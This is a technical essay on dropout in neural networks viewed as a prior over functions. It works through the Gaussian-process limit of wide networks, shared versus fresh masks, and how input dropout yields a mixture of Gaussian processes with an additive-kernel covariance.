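# Dropout as a prior over functions, and its links to Gaussian processes and approximate Bayesian models

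## Dropout, Gaussian processes and priors over functions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Its input passes through layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large network can overfit, which means that it learns the random noise in its examples as well as the underlying pattern, and then does badly on new cases. Dropout is used to reduce overfitting. At each step of training, it switches off a random selection of units and adjusts the weights of the rest.

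In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton et al. (2012) described dropout as omitting each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability 0.5 each time a training example is presented. They reasoned that if any unit may be missing, no unit can become useful only in combination with particular others.

Dropout also defines a probability distribution over functions, because it switches parts of a function on and off at random. This distribution often matches one that statisticians already know under another name. Some of the matches are exact, some hold only for means and covariances, and some hold only for infinitely wide networks. The difference matters in practice because people also leave dropout on at prediction time and treat the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty, which they usually justify by one of these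 matches.

### Masks and rescaling

In a layer of n units with outputs h₁, …, hₙ, dropout draws a random mask r = (r₁, …, rₙ) and replaces each hᵢ by rᵢhᵢ. Each rᵢ is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so p is the keep probability and 1 − p is the dropout rate. The layer has 2ⁿ possible masks, so training with dropout amounts to training 2ⁿ "thinned" networks that share one set of weights, as Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) put it in *Dropout*. They found that p = 0.5 was close to the best value for hidden units in a wide range of networks. For inputs, the best value was usually closer to 1, and they often used 0.8.

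With dropout, only a fraction p of the signal gets through on average. To correct for this, one can either multiply the trained weights by p at prediction time, or divide the surviving outputs by p during training, so that hᵢ becomes rᵢhᵢ/p, and leave the weights alone afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted suitably. Dividing by p makes the mathematics easier. The multiplier rᵢ/p equals 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1, its variance is (1 − p)/p, and its mean square, the noise second moment μ₂, is p × (1/p²) = 1/p. For example, μ₂ is 2 at p = 0.5 and 1.25 at p = 0.8.

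The zeros in dropout may matter less than the size of the noise. Srivastava and colleagues replaced the on-off multiplier with a Gaussian one of the same mean and variance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate was 0.95%, compared with 1.08% for ordinary dropout. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 12.5%, compared with 12.6%. Results on two data sets are not conclusive, but they make it reasonable to describe dropout by the mean and variance of its noise, as much of the theory does.

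Sources differ on what p stands for. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of keeping a unit, as do Baldi and Sadowski (2013) in *Understanding dropout*, who write the deletion probability as q = 1 − p. In the *Dropout* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library, p is instead the probability of zeroing an element, and the scaling factor is 1/(1 − p). The two conventions are equivalent at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.2 the first keeps one fifth of the units and the second keeps four fifths.

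*Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues, 2014) uses p for both the probability of dropping and the probability of keeping. It introduces p as the proportion of units dropped, but then gives a weight of variance σ² the variance pσ² after dropout, which is correct only if p is the probability of keeping the weight. Its later formula for dropped inputs again uses p as the probability of dropping. Below, p always means the probability of keeping, whatever the source's usage.

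### Priors, posteriors and Gaussian processes

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about an unknown function as a probability distribution over functions. The prior is this distribution before we observe any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs if a given function were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over functions after we observe the data.

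Neal (1994) argued that a prior over a neural network's weights matters because of the prior over functions it implies. Putting the prior on the weights is natural, but a single weight deep inside the network has no meaning that anyone could hold beliefs about. Two quite different distributions over weights can imply the same distribution over functions, in which case they give the same predictions.

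The most convenient prior over functions is the Gaussian process (GP). Duvenaud's thesis, *Automatic Model Construction with Gaussian Processes* (2014), gives the standard definition, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Means and covariances completely determine a joint Gaussian, so a GP needs only a mean function, usually set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′).

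A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

shown here with variance 1 at every input. The length-scale ℓ is the distance over which function values stay correlated. A short length-scale gives rapidly varying functions. As ℓ goes to infinity the kernel becomes 1 for every pair of inputs, every draw from the prior is a flat line, and the input has no effect. When there are several input dimensions one can multiply together a factor of this kind for each, and an infinite length-scale in one dimension then removes that dimension alone.

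Prediction with a GP takes a few lines of linear algebra. Suppose that the data are N observations yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, with independent Gaussian noise of variance s². Let C be the N × N matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), let c be the vector of covariances k(x₀, xᵢ) between a new input x₀ and the training inputs, let y be the vector of observations, and let I be the identity matrix. The posterior for f(x₀) is Gaussian, with

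mean = cᵀ(C + s²I)⁻¹y,

variance = k(x₀, x₀) − cᵀ(C + s²I)⁻¹c.

In a simple example, the kernel is squared-exponential with ℓ = 1, and there are two noise-free observations, f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 2. The covariance between the two training values is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so C has ones on the diagonal and 0.135 off it. For a prediction at the midpoint, x₀ = 1, both entries of c are exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. Both entries of cᵀC⁻¹ are then 0.607/1.135 ≈ 0.534, and the predictive mean is 0.534 × (1 + 2) ≈ 1.60. The variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.534 ≈ 0.35, down from 1 under the prior. At x₀ = 0 the formulas return the observed value 1 with variance 0. At x₀ = 5, far from the data, the mean is about 0.02 and the variance is within a thousandth of 1, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior.

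The formula for the variance does not contain y, so with a fixed kernel and noise level, a GP's uncertainty depends only on the input locations. If the observations had been 100 and −3, the variance at x₀ = 1 would still be 0.35. This uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate nearby, as epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to lack of data) should.

### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

Neural networks and GPs meet when a network becomes very wide. Consider a network with one hidden layer of K units and random weights,

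f(x) = (1/√K) × [w₁h₁(x) + … + w_K h_K(x)].

Each hidden unit has its own randomly drawn weights and bias, and its output hᵢ(x) is a nonlinear function of the input. The output weights wᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ².

Fix two inputs, x and x′. Unit i contributes the pair of numbers wᵢhᵢ(x) and wᵢhᵢ(x′). The pairs are independent from one unit to the next, they all have the same distribution, and their mean is zero. Provided that their variance is finite, the central limit theorem applies: the sum of K such pairs, divided by √K, approaches a joint Gaussian as K grows. Its covariance is that of a single pair,

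k(x, x′) = σ² E[h(x)h(x′)],

where E denotes the average over the random weights inside a hidden unit. The same argument works for any finite number of inputs, so the limit is a GP with this kernel. The result is Neal's, and Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives the argument in this form. The output weights need not be Gaussian. Weights that take only the values +σ and −σ, each with probability one half, lead to the same limit, because only the mean and variance of wᵢ survive in it.

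The factor 1/√K is essential. Duvenaud and colleagues print 1/K instead, but the limit they state follows from 1/√K. With 1/K, the standard deviation of the output would shrink like 1/√K, so a network with 10,000 hidden units would produce values a hundred times too small, and the limit would be the zero function.

In the limit each hidden unit contributes a vanishing share of the output, and Neal remarks that individual units then have no importance. Switching them off at random, with one mask for the whole function, therefore changes at most the overall scale of the limit. The argument does not cover two cases. In the first, the output weights have heavy tails and infinite variance, as with a Cauchy distribution. The prior can still reach a limit under a different scaling, but the limit is not Gaussian, and some individual units keep a noticeable effect however wide the network is. In the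 second, the output weights are Gaussian and the hidden features are fixed. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the network is exactly a GP at any finite K.

Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that deep networks also converge to a GP when the number of hidden layers is fixed and their widths grow together. They also compared GPs with finite Bayesian neural networks (networks with a probability distribution over their weights instead of single values) and found close agreement on five of six data sets. The networks and data sets were small enough for slow, near-exact computation, so the comparison provides little evidence about networks of practical size.

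### Variational inference

Exact posteriors are seldom available. The GP formulas involve inverting an N × N matrix, at a cost that grows as N³, and for a Bayesian neural network there is no formula at all. Variational inference replaces the exact calculation with an optimisation. Write ω for the unknown weights. One chooses a family of manageable distributions q(ω), for instance independent Gaussians with adjustable means and variances, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, KL(q ‖ posterior), which is the average under q of log[q(ω)/p(ω | data)]; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly, since it contains the unknown posterior, but there is an identity that gets round the difficulty:

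log p(data) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior), where L(q) = E_q[log p(data | ω)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising L(q) lowers the divergence by the same amount. Since the divergence cannot be negative, L(q) is a lower bound on log p(data), and one can compute or estimate every quantity in it. Its first term increases as the fit to the data improves, and its second lowers the bound as q moves away from the prior. To predict, one averages the network's output over draws from the fitted q. The method finds the best member of the chosen family, but even that may approximate the posterior poorly. Neal doubts that a Gaussian or other simple family will capture the true posterior of a neural network well, and prefers slower sampling methods that are exact in the limit of long runs.

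### Shared masks, fresh masks and trained weights

"Applying dropout to a function" can mean several things, depending on how long a mask lasts and whether the underlying weights are random or trained. Much of the confusion about dropout's links to Bayesian models comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

A shared mask is drawn once for a whole function and used at every input, so a unit that is off is off everywhere. Each draw gives an ordinary function, and the random draws define a distribution over functions. Duvenaud and colleagues use shared masks when they drop the inputs of a GP. They first draw the mask, then draw a function that depends only on the remaining inputs.

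A fresh mask is drawn for each evaluation, so two inputs get different masks. This is how people train with dropout. In the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) specify new masks for every input point and every pass through the network, and Srivastava and colleagues draw a new thinned network for each training case. With fresh masks, evaluating the network twice at the same input gives two different outputs.

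Sharing one dropout mask across inputs gives a different covariance from drawing a fresh mask for each input, even with a single hidden unit. Suppose the unit outputs 1 at both x and x′, its output weight w is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and p = 0.5. The value at each input is w times a multiplier that is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its distribution is the same under either scheme, with variance 2. With a shared mask, the two values are always identical, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 1. With fresh masks, the two multipliers are independent with mean 1, so the covariance is 1 and the correlation is 0.5.

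In both calculations the weight w was random, as it is under a prior. After training, the weights are fixed and only the mask is random. If training sets w to 3, the output in the example is 0 or 6, with mean 3 and variance 9. This variance depends on the data through the trained weight and need not be related to the variance under the prior. With trained weights, as with random ones, a mask can be shared across a set of test inputs or drawn afresh for each input.

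Srivastava and colleagues used random masks over trained weights to check their shortcut of scaling the weights by p. On the MNIST digits, averaging the predictions of about 50 randomly thinned networks matched the error rate of the single scaled network, and averaging more networks improved on it by less than one standard deviation. They were interested in the average, but Monte Carlo dropout also uses the spread of the same predictions to estimate uncertainty. A good average does not by itself show that the spread measures uncertainty.

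### Dropout in the prior or in the approximate posterior

A Bayesian can treat the random mask as part of the prior or as part of the approximation to the posterior. If it is part of the prior, we assume before seeing any data that each unit or input is present with probability p. Duvenaud and colleagues take this approach. Gal and Ghahramani instead use an ordinary Gaussian prior over the weights, and the mask distribution appears only in q, the approximation they fit to the posterior.

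The readings give different results once there are data. If the mask is part of the prior, Bayes' rule applies to it as to any other unknown, so masks that make the observations more likely gain probability. In the example with f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 2, suppose a shared mask keeps the single input with probability one half. If the mask drops the input, the function is constant (an infinite length-scale) and cannot pass through both values. The probability that the input is kept therefore rises from one half to 1. If the observations have noise of variance 0.1, a constant function remains possible, and the probability rises only to about 0.65.

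This does not happen to a mask with a fixed p inside q. Training moves the weights, but the input is still off in half of all draws, however many observations there are.

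## Dropping hidden features of a Gaussian process

If the mask is part of the prior, the simplest place to put it is on the hidden units of an infinitely wide network. Duvenaud and colleagues found that dropout then only rescales the output, and that a suitable correction removes this effect. Their short proof depends on assumptions about the weights, the features and the mask.

### Why the prior keeps its shape

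This analysis starts from the wide network described earlier, whose K hidden units hᵢ(x) have independent output weights wᵢ with mean zero and variance σ². As K → ∞, the network converges to a GP with kernel k(x, x′) = σ²E[h(x)h(x′)].

Now draw a single mask with keep probability p and use it at every input. Each weight wᵢ becomes rᵢwᵢ. Its mean is still zero. Since rᵢ is 0 or 1, rᵢ² equals rᵢ, so the variance is

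E[rᵢ²wᵢ²] = E[rᵢ] × E[wᵢ²] = pσ².

The new weights are not Gaussian, even if the old ones were, because a proportion 1 − p of them are exactly zero, but only their mean and variance matter in the limit. Unit i now contributes the pair rᵢwᵢhᵢ(x) and rᵢwᵢhᵢ(x′). These pairs are still independent with a common distribution, so the central limit theorem still applies. Because the mask is shared, the same rᵢ multiplies both members of a pair, and their covariance is pσ²E[h(x)h(x′)]. The limit is therefore a GP with kernel pk, where k is the original kernel. Dividing the surviving weights by √p brings their variance back to σ² and restores the original GP exactly. Using a fresh mask for each input would change the shape of the kernel, but *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the limit is still a GP.

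In practice, dropout divides by p rather than √p. The weights then have variance pσ²/p² = σ²/p, so the prior variance doubles at p = 0.5. In the earlier example with two noise-free observations, the prediction at the midpoint would still be 1.60, but its variance would rise from 0.35 to 0.70. With noisy observations, the prediction would change too, because multiplying the kernel by 1/p has the same effect on the posterior mean as multiplying the noise variance by p. Fitting the output variance to the data removes these differences, because the fitted value compensates for the factor of 1/p.

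The first version of the paper, from February 2014, divided the masked weights by p instead of √p. Duvenaud and colleagues gave these weights a variance of p²σ², so dividing by p seemed to restore the prior, and they stated the result for weights with any mean μ. The correct variance is pσ² + p(1 − p)μ². With μ = σ = 1 and p = 0.5, dividing the weights by p gives a variance of 3, not 1. The final version gives the variance as pσ², divides by √p, and assumes that the mean is zero.

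### The distribution stays the same, but the functions change

The result is about the distribution of functions, and an individual function drawn from the prior still changes considerably when dropout removes some of its units. If f is the original function and g is the function after masking, then at any input their covariance and the variance of g both equal p times the variance of f. Their correlation is therefore √p, or about 0.71 at p = 0.5. Two different masks on the same weights give functions with a correlation of only p.

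The prior keeps its shape because the surviving units still make a very large number of independent contributions, with the same distribution as before. Duvenaud and colleagues explain the result by saying that no individual feature contributes more than infinitesimally to the output. That is true here, but it isn't enough to explain the result, because half of the features together contribute a lot.

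We therefore cannot infer from the data which units are on. In a very wide network, almost every mask keeps close to a fraction p of the units, and each such mask leads to the same GP. The observations are equally probable under all these masks, so observing them does not change the masks' probabilities. In the earlier example of a mask on a single input, by contrast, two observations were enough to show that the input was on.

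### Finite networks

With finitely many fixed features and Gaussian weights, the network without dropout is already an exact GP, but dropout changes this model. For a given mask, the network is a GP with kernel

(σ²/pK) × [r₁h₁(x)h₁(x′) + … + r_K h_K(x)h_K(x′)],

and since the mask is random, the prior is a mixture of such GPs, one for each of the 2ᴷ masks. The average of their kernels is the kernel without dropout, so the mean and covariance match exactly at any width. The rest of the distribution does not.

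The size of the discrepancy is easy to calculate when all the features have the same magnitude, for example when each hidden unit outputs either +1 or −1. If M of the K units are on, f(x) is Gaussian with variance σ²M/(pK). The kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the variance, measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. Here it is

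3 × E[M²]/E[M]² = 3 × (1 + (1 − p)/(pK)).

At a keep probability of p = 0.5, the kurtosis is 3.3 for 10 units and 3.003 for 1,000. When p is lower, the network must be wider to get equally close to the Gaussian value of 3. With 10 units and p = 0.1, the kurtosis is 5.7.

Features of equal magnitude are the most favourable case. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs to these units are standard Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3 × (1 + (6/p − 1)/K). It exceeds 3 even without dropout because the hidden features are also random, and dropout increases it further.

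| Hidden units | Equal features, no dropout | Equal features, p = 0.5 | Rectified linear, no dropout | Rectified linear, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.03 | 3.15 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3.003 | 3.015 | 3.033 |

In a finite network, we can also learn about the mask from data. If we observe f(x) = 3 without noise in the ten-unit network with features of ±1, σ = 1 and p = 0.5, the expected number of units that are on rises from 5 to about 6.4. This is because such a large value is more likely when many units are on. The uncertainty at other inputs then depends on the observed values, which cannot happen in a GP with a fixed kernel. With 1,000 units, the same observation raises the expected number only from 500 to about 502.

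### Infinitely many features are not always enough

By Mercer's theorem, any kernel is an inner product of features. Duvenaud and colleagues use this to turn any GP into a network with one hidden layer. But the same GP has many such representations, and the effect of dropout depends on which one is used.

The squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 is an example. One can expand it as a sum of products hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′) with

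hⱼ(x) = exp(−x²/2) × xʲ/√(j!), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

A sum of these features with independent standard Gaussian weights is exactly the GP. At x = 0, every feature except h₀ is zero, so dropout with p = 0.5 sets f(0) to zero in half of all draws, and rescaling cannot undo this. Averaging over a very large number of cosine waves with random frequencies and phases gives the same kernel, but each wave contributes very little, so dropout only rescales the prior. "Dropout on the hidden features of a GP" is therefore well defined only once the features are specified.

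The general requirement is the Lindeberg condition, which roughly means that no single weight accounts for a noticeable share of the total variance. In *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, Der and Lee apply it to networks whose weights are independent but not identically distributed. In their example of a violation, the j-th weight is +2⁻ʲ or −2⁻ʲ with equal probability, and the hidden units output ±1. Even with infinitely many units, f(x) is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Dropout with p = 0.5 makes this distribution triangular, and rescaling cannot make it uniform again.

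### Weights with a non-zero mean

If every weight has the same non-zero mean μ, the average output grows like √K and the network has no limit. One remedy is to set the mean to m/√K for some constant m. The limit is then a GP with mean function m E[h(x)] and the usual kernel k.

Dropout multiplies both this mean function and the kernel by p. Dividing the weights by √p restores the kernel but leaves the mean function at √p times its original value. Dividing them by p restores the mean function but leaves the kernel at 1/p times its original value. Because no single rescaling restores both, dropout changes this prior, making the random part of the function larger relative to the mean.

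Such priors are of some practical interest. *Richer priors for infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2019) extended the GP limit to deep networks whose weights have non-zero means. With independent zero-mean weights, the functions drawn from very deep rectified networks depend on little more than the length of the input vector. Tsuchida et al. found that certain non-zero means reduce this problem.

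### Heavy-tailed weights

The central limit theorem does not apply if the weights have infinite variance, but dropout still only rescales the prior. Neal proposed weights with a symmetric stable distribution. Such a distribution has an index α between 0 and 2, and the sum of n independent copies, divided by n^(1/α), has the same distribution as a single copy. The Gaussian has α = 2 and the Cauchy has α = 1. The variance is infinite for any α below 2.

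Der and Lee proved that a network with stable weights, bounded hidden units and a scaling factor of K^(−1/α) converges to a stable process. They describe the limit by its characteristic function, which is the average of exp(i[t₁f(x₁) + … + t_d f(x_d)]) for any constants t₁, …, t_d, and which determines the joint distribution completely. For weights of spread σ it is

exp(−σ^α E|t₁h(x₁) + … + t_d h(x_d)|^α).

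A shared mask replaces h by rh at every input. Since r is 0 or 1, this multiplies the expectation by p, which has the same effect as replacing σ by p^(1/α)σ. Dividing the weights by p^(1/α) therefore restores the original prior exactly. This divisor is √p for Gaussian weights and p for Cauchy weights, so dropout's usual division by p is exactly right in the Cauchy case.

This case also shows that the result does not require each feature to make an "infinitesimal contribution". Under heavy-tailed priors, the units that keep large weights can represent "hidden features", as *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) notes, and removing one of them visibly changes the function. Across the whole prior, though, dropout only makes large weights rarer. Because the tails follow a power law, this is equivalent to shrinking all the weights.

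Neal saw no feasible way to make predictions directly from the heavy-tailed limit. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) shows that the limit becomes Gaussian once we condition on a positive random variable in each layer, which makes inference possible.

### Training is a different matter

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, cite the result as showing that dropout "has no regularization effect on infinitely-wide hidden layers". This claim is stronger than the proof supports, because regularization happens during training, and the proof concerns an untrained network with random, independent weights and one dropout mask shared by all inputs.

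Independence matters because dropout is supposed to stop units from becoming useful only in combination. In a trained network, two units may have large weights that nearly cancel, so removing one changes the output drastically. A prior with independent weights has no such arrangements for dropout to break up. Tsuchida and colleagues discuss how training can make the weights within a layer dependent, and study a class of dependent weights for which the limit is a mixture of GPs with different kernel parameters. Dividing by √p still works within each component of the mixture if the weights share only a random scale, but not if they share a random mean.

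The effect of dropping features also depends on how long the mask lasts. In *On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks*, Yang and Wang (2022) studied networks in which a random mask removes connections once, before training, and then stays fixed. They analyzed the neural tangent kernel, which is computed from the gradients of the output with respect to the weights and describes how certain very wide networks learn. In a rectified network with L hidden layers, random removal multiplies this kernel by pᴸ, and dividing the surviving weights by √p removes the factor. Even without this correction, the factor cancels from the predictions of the corresponding kernel method. Yang and Wang call removing whole units "trivial", since it only makes the network narrower. So for a fixed mask, the no-effect result extends to training, at least for these very wide networks.

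Ordinary dropout draws a new mask at every training step. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, analysed what this does to wide networks with one hidden layer. They scale the output by 1/K so that the hidden features can change substantially during training. With p fixed, the effect of dropout disappears in the wide limit if the learning rate (the size of each training step) also shrinks to zero. If the learning rate stays constant, the effect remains, because only a random fraction p of the units move at each step, by 1/p times the usual amount. Chizat and colleagues argue that this may help some features take larger steps than the curvature of the training loss would otherwise allow. Their theorems assume squared loss and bounded, smooth hidden units, so they do not cover the large networks in which people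 use dropout today, but they do show that dropout can affect an infinitely wide layer.

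## Dropping inputs: mixtures and additive Gaussian processes

Dropout on the inputs changes a GP prior much more than dropout on a wide hidden layer, because a function usually has few inputs and the mask determines which of them it can depend on. Duvenaud and colleagues showed that, with a shared mask, the resulting prior is a mixture of GPs. This mixture has the same mean and covariance as an additive GP, whose kernel is a sum of terms that each depend on a subset of the inputs.

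### One Gaussian process for each subset of inputs

Suppose there are D inputs and the kernel is a product with one factor for each,

k(x, x′) = k₁(x₁, x₁′) × … × k_D(x_D, x_D′),

where every factor equals 1 when its two arguments coincide. The squared-exponential kernel has this form. If the shared mask switches input d off, the factor k_d becomes 1, and the function is a draw from a GP whose kernel k_r is the product of the factors that remain.

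Setting an input to zero, as dropout does in a network, has the same effect as removing its factor from the product kernel if each factor depends only on the difference between its arguments. A masked input is zero at both points, so the difference is zero and the factor is 1. Dividing the surviving inputs by p only shortens their length-scales to p times the original values, so the rest of this section omits that step.

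A particular mask with m of the D inputs on has probability pᵐ(1 − p)^(D−m). The prior is a mixture of 2ᴰ GPs, one for each mask, so three inputs give eight components and thirty give over a billion. In the component with every input off, draws are constant functions whose height has a standard Gaussian distribution.

All the components have variance 1 at every point, so the value of the function at any single point is exactly standard Gaussian, whatever the mask. Input dropout needs no correction like the √p for hidden units, and it does not produce the heavier tails that hidden-unit dropout gives single values in a finite network. The mixture shows only in the way that values at different points vary together. (This relies on each factor being 1 at zero distance. If the factors had variances of their own, functions with more inputs on would be larger or smaller than the rest.)

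### The covariance as a product

Every component has mean zero, so the covariance of the mixture is the average of k_r over the masks. The entries of the mask are independent, which means that the average of the product is the product of the averages. Factor d is 1 with probability 1 − p and k_d with probability p. The covariance, or dropout kernel, is therefore

k_drop(x, x′) = (1 − p + pk₁) × … × (1 − p + pk_D).

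For two inputs, multiplying out the brackets gives

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)k₁ + p(1 − p)k₂ + p²k₁k₂,

with one term for each subset of inputs. Duvenaud and colleagues write the covariance as this kind of sum, which for thirty inputs has over a billion terms. The product has thirty factors.

The same kernel was in use before dropout. *High-Dimensional Non-Linear Variable Selection through Hierarchical Kernel Learning* (Bach, 2009) expands the product of (1 + αk_d) over all inputs into a sum over subsets, in which a subset of size m has weight αᵐ. If α = p/(1 − p), the dropout kernel is (1 − p)ᴰ times this "all-subset" kernel. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) gives each subset size its own variance and shows how to evaluate the sum in a number of steps proportional to D². The dropout kernel is the special case in which p alone sets all these variances.

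A GP with this kernel is additive because adding kernels corresponds to adding independent functions. With two inputs and p = 0.5, a draw from the additive GP is the sum of a random constant, a function of x₁, a function of x₂ and a function of both, each with variance 1/4. A draw from the mixture is a single function of one of these four types, with variance 1.

### Correlation between distant points

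Under the original kernel, two points have a high covariance only if they are close on every input. Consider three inputs, and two points that have the same value of x₁ but are many length-scales apart on x₂ and x₃. Then k₁ = 1, while k₂ and k₃ are practically zero, so the original covariance is practically zero as well. With p = 0.5, the dropout kernel gives

1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This covariance comes from the two masks that switch off both x₂ and x₃. Each has probability 1/8, and under either the function has the same value at both points.

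If the points are far apart on all three inputs, the covariance is still 0.5³ = 0.125. Only the mask with every input off contributes, and it makes the function constant. In general, each input on which the points are far apart multiplies the covariance by 1 − p.

| Number of inputs on which the points agree | Original kernel | Dropout kernel, p = 0.5 | Dropout kernel, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
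| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.008 |

An observation can therefore affect predictions at distant points that share some of its input values. Duvenaud and colleagues suggest this helps explain why dropout sometimes improves generalization. The strength of the effect depends on the weight given to small subsets, which falls quickly as D grows if p stays fixed.

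### Infinite length-scales and variable selection

Duvenaud and colleagues also describe the mixture as a prior on length-scales. Each length-scale is infinite with probability 1 − p, which removes the input, and keeps its ordinary value with probability p. They call this a "spike-and-slab" prior, a term from variable selection, the problem of finding which inputs affect an outcome. The spike is a lump of probability on the value that removes an input, and the slab is a spread-out distribution over the other values. Strictly speaking, input dropout has a slab only if the ordinary length-scales have a continuous prior of their own, because a fixed length-scale is a single value.

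This reading covers more kernels than the product formula does. Some common kernels, such as the usual Matérn family, depend on a weighted distance over all inputs and do not split into one factor per input, so their average over masks does not reduce to a product. An infinite length-scale still removes an input from these kernels, and the prior is still a mixture of 2ᴰ GPs.

The usual way to select inputs in a GP is automatic relevance determination, which gives each input its own length-scale and fits the length-scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observations averaged over the functions in the prior. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) illustrates this with 120 observations of a function of two inputs, only the first of which affects the output. The fitted length-scales were about 1.7 for the first input and about 140 for the second, so the fitted function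 was nearly flat along the second. But the second length-scale remained finite, and the method gives no probability that the input is irrelevant.

A spike-and-slab prior does give such a probability. *Variable Selection for Nonparametric Gaussian Process Priors* (Savitsky, Vannucci and Sha, 2011) used one for GPs, following 2006 work by Linkletter and colleagues that predates the first dropout paper by six years. Input d multiplies the kernel by ρ_d raised to the power (x_d − x_d′)², where ρ_d lies between 0 and 1. An input that is off has ρ_d = 1, which corresponds to an infinite length-scale, while an input that is on has a uniform prior on ρ_d between 0 and 1. In a simulation with 80 observations and 20 inputs, four of them relevant, the estimates of ρ_d for the irrelevant inputs all fell somewhat below 1 when the model had only the slab. Adding the spike moved them very close to 1.

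The two methods differ most in the choice of p. Savitsky and colleagues gave each input a prior probability of 0.025 of being on, which reflects a belief that few inputs matter, whereas Srivastava and colleagues often kept inputs with probability 0.8. With 1,000 inputs, the expected number on is 25 for p = 0.025 and 800 for p = 0.8.

Jiang and Tokdar (2019), in *Variable Selection Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression*, give a theoretical reason to prefer small subsets. They proved that the total posterior probability of all wrong subsets goes to zero as data accumulate, even if the number of candidate inputs grows much faster than the number of observations. The proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs, a true function of limited smoothness that depends on a fixed number of inputs, and a prior that heavily penalises large subsets. A fixed p does not satisfy the last condition as the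 number of inputs grows, because nearly all masks then keep about pD inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply in that case, although selection may still work.

Computing the exact posterior over masks requires fitting 2ᴰ GPs, so for more than a few inputs people have to approximate it. Savitsky and colleagues used a random search that adds, deletes or swaps inputs. Dance and Paige (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes*, note that this search took nearly three hours with 100 observations and 1,000 inputs. They replaced the spike with a very narrow Gaussian and used variational inference. Their method matched the accuracy of the random search and ran up to 1,000 times faster.

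### What the additive Gaussian process preserves

The mixture and the additive GP both have mean zero and the same covariance between every pair of points. Their values at any single point are standard Gaussian, but their joint distributions over two or more points differ. Duvenaud and colleagues describe the dropout prior as non-Gaussian with the same first two moments as the additive GP, and in his thesis Duvenaud calls additive GPs an approximation to the mixture.

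The two priors differ, for example, for two points that are far apart on all three inputs, with p = 0.5. Under the mixture, their values are identical in one draw out of eight and independent in the other seven. Under the additive GP, their values are Gaussian with correlation 0.125 and have zero probability of being identical.

Matching the mean and covariance is still useful, because some calculations need nothing else. One example is finding the best linear predictor, the weighted sum of the observations with the smallest expected squared error. Its weights depend only on means and covariances, so they are the same for both priors. For the additive GP, this predictor is the posterior mean. The additive GP's posterior variance is therefore the predictor's expected squared error when the function comes from the mixture. But this error is an average over all the data sets that the prior might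 produce, and it may be far from the right variance for the observed data set.

A single observation is enough to show this. Take the two points that agree on one input out of three, whose covariance is 0.25, and suppose that we observe the value y at the first point without noise. Under the mixture, the value at the second point is also y with probability 1/4, and otherwise it is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. Its mean is y/4, as in the additive GP. Its variance is

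0.75 + 0.1875y²,

which is 0.75 for y = 0, 0.94 for y = 1 and 2.44 for y = 3. The additive GP has a variance of 0.94 in all three cases. At y = 3 the mixture is more uncertain about the second point than it was before the observation, because the value there may be 3 or may be something quite ordinary.

Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call it "somewhat disappointing" that the predictive covariance of a GP with a given kernel does not depend on the observed outputs. They remove this limitation by making the kernel random, as a dropout mask does. The outputs in their model scale the whole predictive covariance by a common factor, while the outputs in the dropout mixture can also change which inputs matter.

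The additive GP is exact for some models, such as a very wide network in which each hidden unit has its own fixed random mask over the inputs. The output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it is a GP by the central limit theorem. If the network without masks has kernel k, the kernel of this GP is the average of k_r over the masks. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) uses kernels of this kind to study sparsely connected networks, and identifies the dropout kernel as the case in which the number of connected inputs is binomial. If all the hidden units share one random mask instead, the result is the mixture.

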